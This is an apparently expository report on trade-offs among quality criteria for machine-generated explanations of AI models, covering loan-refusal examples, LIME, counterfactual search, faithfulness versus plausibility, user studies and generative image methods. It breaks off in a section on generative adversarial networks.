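# Trade-offs among quality criteria for machine-generated explanations, and how the generation method shapes them

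## What generated explanations are and how they are judged

A generated explanation is an account of an AI model's behaviour that a program produces. A modern model can combine millions of internal numbers to reach one output, and nobody can follow that process by reading the numbers, so researchers write software to explain it. The *target model* is the model being explained, and the *generator* is the procedure that produces the explanation. The generator may be a search algorithm, an image generator or a language model, and is sometimes the target model itself. The explanation may be an edited image, a changed data record, a list of weights or a passage of text. Readers want it to be true of the target model, realistic, short, convincing and easy to learn from. Improving an explanation on one of these criteria often makes it worse on another, and it is rarely obvious whether a better generator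 would have avoided the loss.

### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and for an applicant earning £30,000 a year the output is a refusal.

One kind of generator gives each item in the application a weight for how far that item pushed the output towards refusal. For example, income might get 0.40, existing debt 0.15 and time in the current job 0.05. The list ranks the items but doesn't include advice on what to change.

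A *counterfactual* is a changed version of the application that makes the target model give a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses this case, in which an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have been offered it with an income of £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, so that it describes the "closest possible world" in which the decision is different. Counterfactuals are found by a search that needs only the model's outputs.

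The bank can also send a written reason for its refusal, as American credit law has long required. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares this legal practice with counterfactual explanations. The regulation's sample form includes reasons such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and in practice a notice lists no more than four. Official guidance suggests finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of other applicants. A counterfactual instead identifies the change that would most easily reverse the decision, so the two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. Barocas and colleagues worry that a counterfactual might hide that a decision depended largely on something the applicant cannot change, such as race.

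The last kind of explanation requires the bank's model to be a language model that reads the application as text. Such a model works on long lists of numbers, called *activations*, between reading words and producing them (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one language model to turn such a list into text and another to turn the text back into the list (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). For the refused applicant, the text might read, "loan assessment, insecure employment, a negative decision about to follow". It describes the model's state at one layer and one point in the application, and the reader has to infer what that state had to do with the refusal.

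### The criteria and their measures

In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected the formulas researchers use to grade explanations. They found that some terms refer to several different quantities, and that some quantities have more than one name. The table gives the definitions used in the rest of this report.

| Criterion | Meaning | A common measure |
|---|---|---|
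| Validity | The counterfactual does change the target model's output as intended | Share of proposed counterfactuals that work |
| Closeness | The counterfactual differs little from the original input | Gower distance |
| Simplicity | The reader has little to take in | Number of features, changes, concepts or words |
| Realism | A generated example resembles real data | Distance to the nearest real records |
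| Fidelity | The explanation reproduces the target model's outputs | Rate of agreement with those outputs |
| Faithfulness | The explanation accurately reflects what the target model computes or has learned | Effect of erasing the features it ranks highest |
| Plausibility | A reader finds the explanation convincing, true or not | Readers' ratings or choices |
| Learnability | A reader, human or machine, can learn from the explanation to do the task or predict the target model | Simulatability |

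Validity is the easiest criterion to check, by running the changed applications through the model. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) describes counting how many of the proposed counterfactuals actually change the model's decision. The count applies only to the current model and to the record exactly as written. Lenders routinely retrain their models, so an applicant who spends a year raising her income may face a different one. If she raises it by changing jobs, she also resets her length of employment and may be refused even at the income the counterfactual named.

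Gower distance, the usual measure of closeness for records that mix numbers and categories, is an average over all features. A numerical feature contributes the size of its change divided by the range of that feature in the data, so if incomes span £100,000, a £15,000 rise contributes 0.15. A categorical feature contributes 0 if it stays the same and 1 if it changes. Because this scaling depends on the data, it does not reflect how hard a change would be for a particular applicant. Barocas and colleagues point out that, under any such scaling, a year in the job might count the same as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's.

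Researchers mostly measure simplicity by counting. For a counterfactual, they count the changed features, which is often called sparsity. *NICE* (2021) illustrates the problem with this measure: advice to find a $200 raise and advice to find a $10,000 raise both change one feature. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands, but concede that the available formulas essentially measure size. A long sentence about wages may well take less effort to understand than a short one about debt-service ratios.

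Realism is also measured by a proxy, the average distance from the generated record to its *k* nearest neighbours among real ones. *CountARFactuals* (2024) shows that this measure can fail when *k* is 1, because a generated record can then score as realistic by being close to a single unusual borrower in a region where almost no others exist. Even a realistic record may be useless as advice, so *P²CE* (2026) separates what is probable under the data from what the particular person could achieve.

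Fidelity applies most directly when the explanation can itself make predictions, as a short list of rules can. An evaluator can run the rules and the target model on the same applications and record how often they agree. If they agree 90 per cent of the time, the explanation is still wrong in one case in ten, and nothing shows which cases those are. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the deeper objection that an explanation can match a model's outputs while misdescribing how the model computes them. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history and never use race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, a rule based on race could still match the model's outputs fairly well. Rudin suspects that ProPublica, a news organisation, made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used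 in American courts. ProPublica built a linear model of the score that depended on race and concluded that the score did too.

Fidelity is therefore the weaker notion, and faithfulness needs its own test. Researchers can't directly compare an explanation with the model's true reasoning, so they usually remove some of the input features and measure how much the output changes. *Comprehensiveness* is the change when the features that the explanation ranks highest are removed, which should be large, and *sufficiency* is the change when only those features are kept, which should be small.

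Erasing a feature means replacing its value with another, and the choice of replacement can greatly change the score. Suppose the model gives our applicant an 80% probability of refusal and the explanation ranks income first. Replacing the applicant's £30,000 income with the average might lower the probability to 30%, giving a comprehensiveness score of 0.50. Replacing it with zero might instead raise the probability to 85%, giving a score of 0.05 for the same explanation of the same decision. The test also treats each feature's contribution as separate, so it can misjudge a model in which debt matters only at low incomes.

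Descriptions of activations have their own measure, the *reconstruction score*, which is the share of an activation's variation that the second language model recovers from the text alone. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can carry enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. This gap resembles the one Rudin found between matching outputs and matching the computation.

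Researchers measure plausibility by asking people to rate an explanation or choose the best of several. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, consider such choices only a rough approximation of plausibility, and not a measure of whether the reader understood the explanation.

Understanding is what *simulatability* is meant to catch. In forward simulation the reader receives an input and the explanation and must predict the target model's output; in counterfactual simulation the reader must pick the change to the input that would alter it. The figure that matters is the gain over a reader who had no explanation. Pinto and Paquette value these tests because success seems to need an explanation that is both accurate and understood. They add a caveat: if the model is simple enough, a participant can match patterns correctly without knowing what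 the features mean or what the model is for. (Studies of what readers actually learn come later.)

### Faithfulness without plausibility, and the reverse

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is whether an explanation is true of the model, from plausibility, which is whether it is convincing. Its example of plausibility alone is a text generator that learns from explanations people have written. The generator produces the kind of reason a person would give, but nothing in its training ties that reason to the decision it accompanies. In a case from Pinto and Paquette, who study software for schools, a model predicts that a pupil is disengaged because the pupil did well on a problem. This reason makes no sense, but if it is what the model computed, the explanation is faithful, and its strangeness is a useful sign that the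 model has picked up noise.

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to mistake a persuasive explanation for a faithful one. A judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive but false explanation may be worse off than one who sees no explanation. They also deny that people's success at a task proves an explanation is faithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words in a text whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model reached its answers.

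From this they conclude that human judgement has no place in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. This rule seems right about ratings but a little too strong as stated. A loan officer who knows that the model never receives the applicant's postcode can reject an explanation that cites the postcode as an input, without understanding much else about the model.

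They are more guarded about fidelity. They observe that treating agreement in outputs as a sign of faithfulness requires assuming that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The assumption fails for Rudin's race rule.

How much faithfulness a reader needs is in dispute. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, describe a clinician who receives a recommended change of dose with weights attached, such as age +0.12 and kidney function +0.15. The weights help an engineer validate the model, but the clinician wants to know why the change makes medical sense. Many users do ask for that kind of rationale, but a good medical rationale can accompany a recommendation that the model reached for other reasons. This mismatch matters to the refused borrower. The American regulation requires the lender to disclose "the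 actual reasons for denial", so it effectively requires a faithful explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and somebody will always find an input on which it misleads.

### Three uses of one word

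Work on counterfactuals mostly uses "plausibility" in a different sense. In *counterfactuals* (2023), which documents a software package, an example is plausible if it is realistic, meaning close to the real data, regardless of any reader's opinion. The essay *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the word yet another meaning. It calls a claim in a description of activations plausible if the claim is true of the passage the model was reading, as when the description mentions dogs and the passage is about greyhounds. The essay avoids the word "true" because it could suggest that the claim matches the model's computation, which the authors cannot check.

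From here on, *plausibility* means only that a reader finds the explanation convincing. *Realism* is resemblance to real data, and *source support* is agreement with the text the target model was reading. *Confabulation* is making fluent, specific claims that the text contradicts or does not support.

The meaning of "faithfulness" also varies, though less widely. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applies the term to single claims, each of which must be true of the activation and grounded in it. It explicitly excludes what the model later computes from that activation.

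### What counts as a trade-off

One explanation *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The explanations that no other explanation dominates form the *Pareto-optimal* set. Within this set, an explanation that is better than another on one criterion is worse on some other criterion.

Suppose the refused applicant has three valid counterfactuals. One raises her income to £45,000, another raises it to £37,000 and pays off £3,000 of debt, and the third raises it to £40,000 and pays off the same £3,000. If a pound of debt counts the same as a pound of income, the £45,000 version is simpler because it makes only one change, while the £37,000 version is closer because its changes total £10,000 rather than £15,000. Neither is better on both criteria. The £40,000 version is eliminated because it needs as many changes as the £37,000 version and a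 larger total change. It could return if realism were also a criterion and more real borrowers resembled it, so whether an explanation survives depends on which criteria are chosen.

*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes a well-known search of this type, Multi-Objective Counterfactuals, which scores candidates on validity, closeness, simplicity and realism and keeps those that no other candidate dominates. The paper's own method ranks the criteria by priority instead. Other methods combine the criteria in a weighted sum, which yields one answer but makes the trade-off between them harder to see. *counterfactuals* favours giving users the whole set, since one option may suit preferences they never stated. Barocas and colleagues see a practical limit to this, because an outsider with enough counterfactuals can begin to work out the model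 itself, which lenders want to protect.

Some criteria improve together. For example, a counterfactual that makes few changes to the input tends to stay close to it. When a method produces explanations that are more realistic but less close, this does not prove that the two criteria trade off, because the method may have missed an explanation that was better on both.

### Where a conflict can come from

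Some conflicts between criteria follow from their definitions. Rudin argues that an explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. So when a model is too complicated for a person to take in, its explanation cannot be both fully faithful and simple. A three-line scoring rule, however, is its own faithful and simple explanation, and Rudin holds that for tables of meaningful features such models often predict about as well as opaque ones. Narrowing the question also eases the conflict, since an explanation of one refusal by a bank can be shorter than an explanation of all the bank's decisions.

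Other trade-offs come from the *generator's objective*, meaning what its training or search rewards. Training on human-written reasons rewards a text generator for sounding like a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstruction objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They rely on a suitable starting point and an added penalty to keep it readable. In such cases, a different objective might improve explanations on one criterion without worsening them on another.

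The remaining source is *what the target model has learned*. Barocas and colleagues imagine a credit model that gives higher scores to people with two to four years in their job and lower scores to those with five or more. A faithful explanation for a borrower in her sixth year would be that she has stayed in her job too long, which she would find hard to believe. Changing the generator could make the explanation more believable only by making it less faithful, so the bank would have to retrain the model to get an explanation that is both.

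In principle, experiments can show whether a conflict between criteria comes from the generator, the target model, or the definitions of the criteria. One can change the generator while keeping the target model, or retrain the model while keeping the generator, and see whether the conflict goes away. If it persists in both cases, the definitions are the likely cause, though it may be that nobody has tried the right generator yet.

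## Simple stand-in models and nearest changed inputs (2016–2019)

Two early explanation methods are useful starting points for tracing conflicts between quality criteria because each optimises an explicit formula. LIME, from 2016, fits a simple stand-in model to the target model's outputs, and its formula trades fidelity against simplicity. The counterfactual search that Wachter and colleagues published in 2017 looks for the nearest input that produces a different output. Its formula rewards closeness but has no term for realism.

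### Fitting a stand-in around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave up on matching a complicated model everywhere and tried to match it only near the input that needs explaining. For that input, LIME returns the stand-in *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the target model and L is the misfit between it and the stand-in. To compute L, LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a written loan application, and runs both models on each copy. It squares the difference between their outputs, multiplies each square by the copy's weight π, and adds up the results. The weight is close to 1 for copies that resemble the original and falls towards 0 as they differ more from it. A width parameter controls how fast it falls.

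Ω is a penalty for complexity. It might be the number of features with nonzero weight in a linear formula, or the depth of a decision tree. In the experiments, the penalty was zero for up to *K* features and infinite beyond that, which made *K* a hard limit. So the user chooses *K*, and LIME searches for the best fit with at most *K* features. The search is approximate because solving the problem exactly is intractable.

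The stand-in uses features a person can recognise, such as the presence of a word or an image patch, even if the target model uses different ones. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that these features can be inadequate. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches will explain why. There may also be no faithful linear stand-in if the target model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input.

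"Why Should I Trust You?: Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, so it was known which features an explanation should contain. When allowed ten features, the explanations recovered more than 90% of them. The paper also describes a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 participants trusted this classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Neither experiment is a demanding test of the trade-off between fidelity and simplicity, because the classifiers in the first were as simple as their explanations and the classifier in the second relied almost entirely on one cue.

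### What a missing feature costs

For example, suppose the bank's model refuses an application only when income is low and debt is high. Let x₁ be 1 for low income and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 for high debt and 0 otherwise. The output is then x₁·x₂, where 1 means refusal. Assume the four possible applications have equal weight.

| Low income (x₁) | High debt (x₂) | Target's output | Best fit on income alone | Best additive fit |
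|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The target's outputs average 0.25, and their squared distances from that average add up to 0.75, which is the variation a stand-in has to explain. The best formula using income alone has squared errors totaling 0.5, so it explains one third of the variation. The best additive formula, −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, has squared errors totaling 0.25, so it explains two thirds, although it is slightly wrong about every application. Adding an x₁·x₂ term explains all of the variation.

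No fitting procedure can beat these figures while the target, the weights and the building blocks stay the same, but a narrower neighbourhood changes them. For the applicant who has both problems, suppose LIME ignores the application that has neither. The formula x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits the remaining three applications perfectly, but it gives an impossible probability of −1 for the ignored one. The best fit on income alone gets worse, explaining only a quarter of the variation. Wachter and colleagues likewise argued in 2017 that a local stand-in has to balance how closely it fits, how easily a person can follow it and how large a region it covers. They also noted that nobody had yet studied how to convey such limits to lay readers.

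The other way to avoid the conflict between simplicity and fidelity is to give the stand-in a richer vocabulary. If it may use a single feature called "overstretched", meaning low income together with high debt, that feature alone explains everything. By the usual count, the explanation is now both simple and faithful, but the reader has to learn what "overstretched" means.

### What complexity costs a reader

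Experiments suggest that having to learn new terms makes an explanation harder to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people lists of if-then rules describing which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a recommendation, or judged whether changing one observation would alter its correctness. The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and the repetition of terms. New concepts affected performance more than repetition did in every task and in both the food and medicine versions.

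An earlier study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found that almost every increase in complexity made people slower. Extra lines and new concepts slowed them far more than repeated terms did. A feature count would therefore reflect how a new concept like "overstretched" shortens an explanation, but miss most of the reading time it adds. Lage and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, which gave them close control over the rules but does not show how people handle the messier ones that software produces. They also cite earlier work in which larger models were sometimes easier to understand.

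In the largest of these studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Participants saw a model with either two or eight features, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The predictions were identical in every case, so only the presentation could affect the results. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. An analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance found that people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with those who saw no formula.

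People followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, even though following it would have improved their estimates. Those who saw a formula were also less likely to correct the model's large errors on flats with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note that these flats were unusual, which fits their suspicion that the formula had overloaded people's attention. In their third experiment, which asked for an estimate before showing the model, people with a visible formula corrected mistakes better. These results concern laypeople and a simple linear model, but they undermine the assumption that showing more of a model always helps.

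### Judging the whole curve

If every explanation loses some fidelity as it gets simpler, comparing methods at a single length can mislead. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) proposed judging a method along the whole curve of this trade-off, from the most understandable description it can give to the most complete. In the loan example, fidelity rises along the curve from one third to two thirds to 1. Human ratings favour simple descriptions, so researchers who rely on those ratings may end up building persuasive systems. The proposal was partly ethical, because Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to win trust with a simplified description whose limits users cannot understand.

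*TVE* (2023), a later paper on explanations of image models, reduces the curve to the area under it, which equals the average fidelity over all lengths. A single number is convenient for ranking methods, but this one gives an explanation that keeps nine tenths of the image as much weight as one that keeps a tenth. People who need a short explanation care only about the fidelity of short ones.

*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) plots fidelity against the number of features for models that assign several labels at once. The fidelity of its own method, FLEX, rises steadily as features are added, while that of two comparison methods reaches a shallow peak and then declines. The best fit with six features can never be worse than the best fit with five, because the sixth feature can be given a weight of zero. The loss of fidelity beyond the peak therefore comes from the generation method, not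 from a conflict between the criteria. But the comparison favors FLEX, because the paper measures its fidelity on the same cases it was fitted to, where extra features usually help, while the other methods had to predict new cases. With five features or fewer, which is about as much as many readers will take in, all the methods performed similarly.

*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) starts from a chosen error tolerance. It defines *effective complexity* as the smallest number of top-ranked features that must be held fixed to keep the expected error below that tolerance. In the loan example, take the applicant with low income and high debt. If we hold her income fixed and let debt vary, the output will be wrong half the time, so any stricter tolerance requires both features. For an applicant with adequate income and low debt, holding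 income fixed guarantees approval, so one feature is enough. The number of features needed to explain the same model's output can therefore differ between applicants.

An average curve doesn't show such differences. *Tracing Back Music Emotion Predictions to Sound Sources and Intuitive Perceptual Qualities* (2021) used a version of LIME to explain a model's judgements about music in terms of the instruments playing. Half of the stand-ins explained more than 86% of the variation in the model's output. Fidelity and complexity seemed related across the dataset, but the relation disappeared when the researchers looked at explanations one by one.

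A curve that uses LIME's own fit score as its fidelity axis can also favor the worse explanation. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez ran LIME on a decision tree whose rules they knew, first with the original features and then after overwriting three random features with an absurd value. LIME's score for how well the stand-in fitted rose from 0.13 to 0.39 after the corruption. Yet the original explanation ranked the right features at the top, while the later one got wrong which features counted for and against the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues had thought LIME fairly robust to the noise in its random sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in the fitting that users should not overlook.

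### Moving the curve by changing the target

These methods take the target model as given. Developers can also change the model, and Subhash and colleagues note that adding a penalty during training can push it towards simpler explanations.

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, went further and replaced the last step of the model. They kept a neural network's internal representation of a text but used a classic method to make the decision, such as a vote among the most similar training examples. If 50 examples vote, showing all 50 is completely faithful but tiring to read. Showing only 5 of them is simpler but hides most of the vote. The developer can also let only 5 examples vote and show all 5, which makes the explanation both faithful and simple but may make the predictions worse.

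The conflict remains, but it now lowers accuracy. In the tests on toxic speech and on logical relations between sentences, the loss was mostly small. Depending on the dataset, between 12% and 27% of the comparisons with the original network showed a statistically significant difference, and some of those favoured the replacement. The explanations are true only of the replacement, so someone refused by the original network would learn nothing certain about that refusal.

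### Searching for the nearest different outcome

Counterfactuals avoid the simplicity problem by explaining much less. Wachter and colleagues hold that an applicant need not understand any of a model's internal logic to use one. Their search looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ·(*f*(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the squared difference between the model's output for x′ and the desired output y′, and the second is the distance between x′ and the original input x. When λ is small, the search can stay close to x and miss the desired output, so the procedure raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. It starts from several random points and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

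Their first demonstration shows that this formula can produce nonsensical inputs. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but with ordinary squared distance the search produced race values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −0.4. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the search produced nonsensical grade averages instead, changing one student's from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4.

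Better scaling fixed this. Wachter and colleagues settled on a distance that adds up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's typical deviation from its median. Minimizing this distance tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which keeps the explanation simple as well as close to the original input. The results were written as readable sentences, for example that one student would have received an average prediction with an exam score of 34.0. For Black students, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. To keep the counterfactuals realistic, a person had to notice each impossible value and add a rule against it, which is manageable with three features.

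It isn't manageable with a photograph. Researchers already knew that tiny changes to an image, often too small to see, could make a classifier give a different label. They called the altered images *adversarial examples*. One standard method, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Wachter and colleagues describe this as "a counterfactual by a different name".

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the classifier's score is a weighted sum of them, with every weight equal to 0.1. Raising each pixel by 0.005, little more than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, raises the score by 5, yet the total change has a length of only 0.5. Getting the same effect from one pixel would mean raising it by 50, which is impossible. A search that minimises ordinary distance will therefore spread the change over the whole image, too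 thinly for a viewer to see, so it explains nothing to them.

Wachter and colleagues suspected that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that coming from a possible world matters at least as much for a counterfactual as being close to the original input. They also concluded that counterfactuals for images would not be reliable until researchers could describe the space of real images. Researchers later tried to do this mainly with generative models.

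### How far away the nearest realistic case is

When the score is linear, it is easy to calculate how much longer a change must be to be realistic. Suppose the applicant's score is 3 times her years in her current job plus 4 times her income, both in suitable units, and must rise by 5. The shortest change that achieves this is (0.6, 0.8), which points in the direction of the weights, (3, 4). It raises the score by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 and has length 1.

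Suppose that in the real data people raise their income by changing jobs, losing 1 unit of tenure for every 2 units of income they gain. Real cases then vary only along the direction (−1, 2). One step in that direction changes the score by −3 + 8 = 5, the amount needed, and has length √5, or about 2.24. The realistic counterfactual is more than twice as far away as the nearest one.

The size of this penalty depends on the angle between the model's weights and the direction in which real cases vary. If real cases varied along (3, 4), there would be no penalty, since the nearest change would already be realistic. If they varied along (4, −3), no realistic change would affect the score, so no realistic counterfactual would exist. A bank could also retrain the model. If the new weights were about −2.24 and 4.47, they would lie along (−1, 2) and have the same overall size as before, so the nearest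 change would again have length 1 and would be realistic.

A generator cannot remove the penalty while the model and the data stay the same; it can only select which of the two changes to show. The unrealistic change still accurately shows how the model behaves, and after 2020 researchers began to test whether making counterfactuals realistic made them less faithful.

### Which of these conflicts are mathematical

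Both examples rest on the fact that restricting a search can never improve its best result. Allowing fewer features cannot improve the best fit, and allowing only realistic cases cannot bring the nearest one closer. Whether the restriction makes the best result worse, and by how much, depends on the target model and the data. The best result stays the same, for example, when the target model needs only one feature or when its weights line up with the data.

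*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) proves stronger incompatibilities, though between different properties. It lists nine properties one might want from a method that generates counterfactuals and proves that seven combinations of them are impossible. The possible combinations give rise to five types of counterfactual. The paper's example is a model that recommends the beach on any hot day, the mountains for climbers in mild weather or skiers in freezing weather, and the cinema otherwise. The table applies the five types to the model's choice of the cinema for a friend who likes reading, on a freezing day.

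| Type | What it claims | Always available? | For the reader on a freezing day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | No case without this value gets this output | No | None |
| Local necessary | Changing this value, to anything else, changes the output for this case | No | None |
| Global sufficient | No case with these values gets this output | Yes | Freezing weather and skiing |
| Sceptical sufficient | The same, using only values this case lacks | No | Hot weather |
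| Credulous sufficient | Making this change alters the output for this case | Yes | Skiing |

One of the theorems is that no method can always give an answer, mention only values the case already has, and guarantee that any replacement for those values will change the output. The example of the reader on a freezing day shows why, because she still goes to the cinema if the weather changes to mild, if her hobby changes to climbing, or if the weather changes to mild and her hobby to skiing.

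Another theorem shows that no method can always give an answer that mentions only new values and guarantees a different output whatever the other features are. For example, a light might be on when exactly one of two switches is up. If both switches start down, putting one up turns the light on only if the other stays down, and putting both up leaves it off.

Methods in these cases lose either a guarantee or the certainty of an answer, and simplicity is also part of the trade-off. Necessary reasons are brief because "had it not been hot" covers every other kind of weather at once. On a hot day with a friend who likes climbing, the outing model has one global necessary reason and eight global sufficient ones. Amgoud and Cooper think people would usually prefer necessary reasons when they exist. Their theorems concern methods that must work for every model and case, so a particular model may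 still allow what the theorems rule out in general, as this one does on hot days.

Amgoud and Cooper treat closeness and realism as ways of choosing between counterfactuals of a given type, not as part of their nine properties, so their theorems do not show that closeness conflicts with realism. The theorems do show that nearly all existing methods, including any search for the nearest changed input, produce credulous sufficient reasons, the least demanding type. Such a counterfactual guarantees a different outcome only if everything else about the case stays the same.

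### Choosing among many counterfactuals

When closeness and realism conflict, someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, object to leaving that choice to the user, because people choose badly from long lists and non-experts cannot easily interpret the quality scores they would need to compare. They instead run nine existing generators and use a fixed procedure to pick one result.

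For one person in a census dataset, the nine generators produced 82 counterfactuals. The procedure removed 5 that did not change the prediction and 18 that changed race, sex or native country. Of the remaining 59, it dropped the 46 that another candidate dominated on closeness, realism and *discriminative power*. Discriminative power is the share of a counterfactual's nearest real neighbours that get the same model output as the counterfactual. It tends to conflict with closeness, because the closest counterfactual lies just across the model's decision boundary, where cases with different outputs mix.

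To choose among the last 13 candidates, the procedure constructed a hypothetical one with the best score any of them achieved on each criterion, then picked the candidate nearest to it. The chosen candidate changed only the person's capital gains, from 0 to 17,327. Most 24-year-olds cannot decide to make such a gain, but the change counted as actionable because the test only checked for changes to a list of forbidden attributes.

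Across four datasets, the procedure had the best average rank, though it rarely came first on any single criterion. It ranked well partly because the average includes the share of cases with an answer and the share with an actionable one, and the procedure filters for both. Its answers are also less simple, and simplicity was not among the three criteria used for the choice. On German credit data, the version with the best rank changed about six features on average, while a popular generator called DiCE changed about two.

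The same results roughly show how often closeness and realism conflict in practice. On the German data, the counterfactuals from a generator called CEM were the closest to the original applicants, at an average distance of 0.62, but were 4.18 from their nearest real neighbours. FACE, which picks its counterfactuals from real records, produced ones that were farther from the applicants (5.05) but closer to their neighbours (1.91). This is the expected trade-off, and it also appears on two of the other datasets. On the census data, however, FACE did worse than CEM on both measures. The averages are not strictly comparable, because the generators failed on different cases. CEM found a counterfactual for only 13% of the German applicants, and FACE for only 10% of the people in the census data.

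On both credit datasets, the implementation of Wachter and colleagues' search produced counterfactuals that were farther from the originals and less realistic than any other generator's, even though its formula explicitly rewards closeness. Stępka and colleagues ran most of the generators with default settings, so the search may have stopped at poor solutions. That kind of weakness is not evidence that the criteria conflict. Choosing more carefully among candidates can partly make up for it, but a selection procedure can only pick a realistic counterfactual if one of its generators has produced one.

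## Image generators and the pursuit of realism (2019–2026)

For photographs, a search for the nearest input that gets a different label mostly finds adversarial examples, whose changes are too faint to see. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) defines both adversarial examples and counterfactuals as images that lie within a chosen distance of the original and get the desired label from the target model. The only difference is that a counterfactual must be reasonably probable under the distribution of real images, while an adversarial example is improbable.

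Nobody knows that distribution, so researchers approximate it with a generative model trained on real images. The search then considers only images x̂ that this model can produce, and looks for the one that maximises

λ·p(y′ | x̂) − d(x̂, x)

Here p(y′ | x̂) is the probability the target model gives to the desired label y′, and d is the distance from the original image x. The formula is close to that of Wachter and colleagues, except that realism now comes from limiting the candidates. That realism is therefore only as good as the generative model, and limiting the candidates also affects how close and how valid a counterfactual can be.

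### Searching through a compressed code

A *variational autoencoder* consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. The networks are trained to reconstruct images accurately and to keep the codes smoothly distributed around zero, so that a point between the codes of two real images usually decodes to something image-like. To find a counterfactual, the search encodes the original image, then repeatedly adjusts the code, decodes it and checks the target model's output until the label changes. Each step takes little computation because the code is short.

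In the earlier loan example, where people gain 2 units of income for every unit of tenure they lose, a code of one number is enough. Raising it by 1 changes the decoded applicant's tenure and income by (−1, 2), which raises her score by the required 5. The shorter but unrealistic change of (0.6, 0.8) corresponds to no code, so the search can't find it. But an applicant who lies slightly off the line that describes the usual pattern has no exact code either. If she is 0.5 units off it, her decoded version differs from her by 0.5 units before the search begins.

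With images, this loss of detail often appears as blur. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) adapted five autoencoders to explain a classifier of simple coloured shapes, then trained a separate detector to distinguish their output from real images. The detector was right 94.9% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The autoencoders' images also mostly failed to change the classifier's output. This failure is little evidence about autoencoders in general, because these versions varied one number of the code at a time instead of searching the whole code, and the researchers had trouble making any single number control the classifier.

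### Training a generator against a detector

A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, also has two parts. A discriminator learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, and a generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Blur makes a generated image easy to detect, so GANs tend to produce sharper images than autoencoders.

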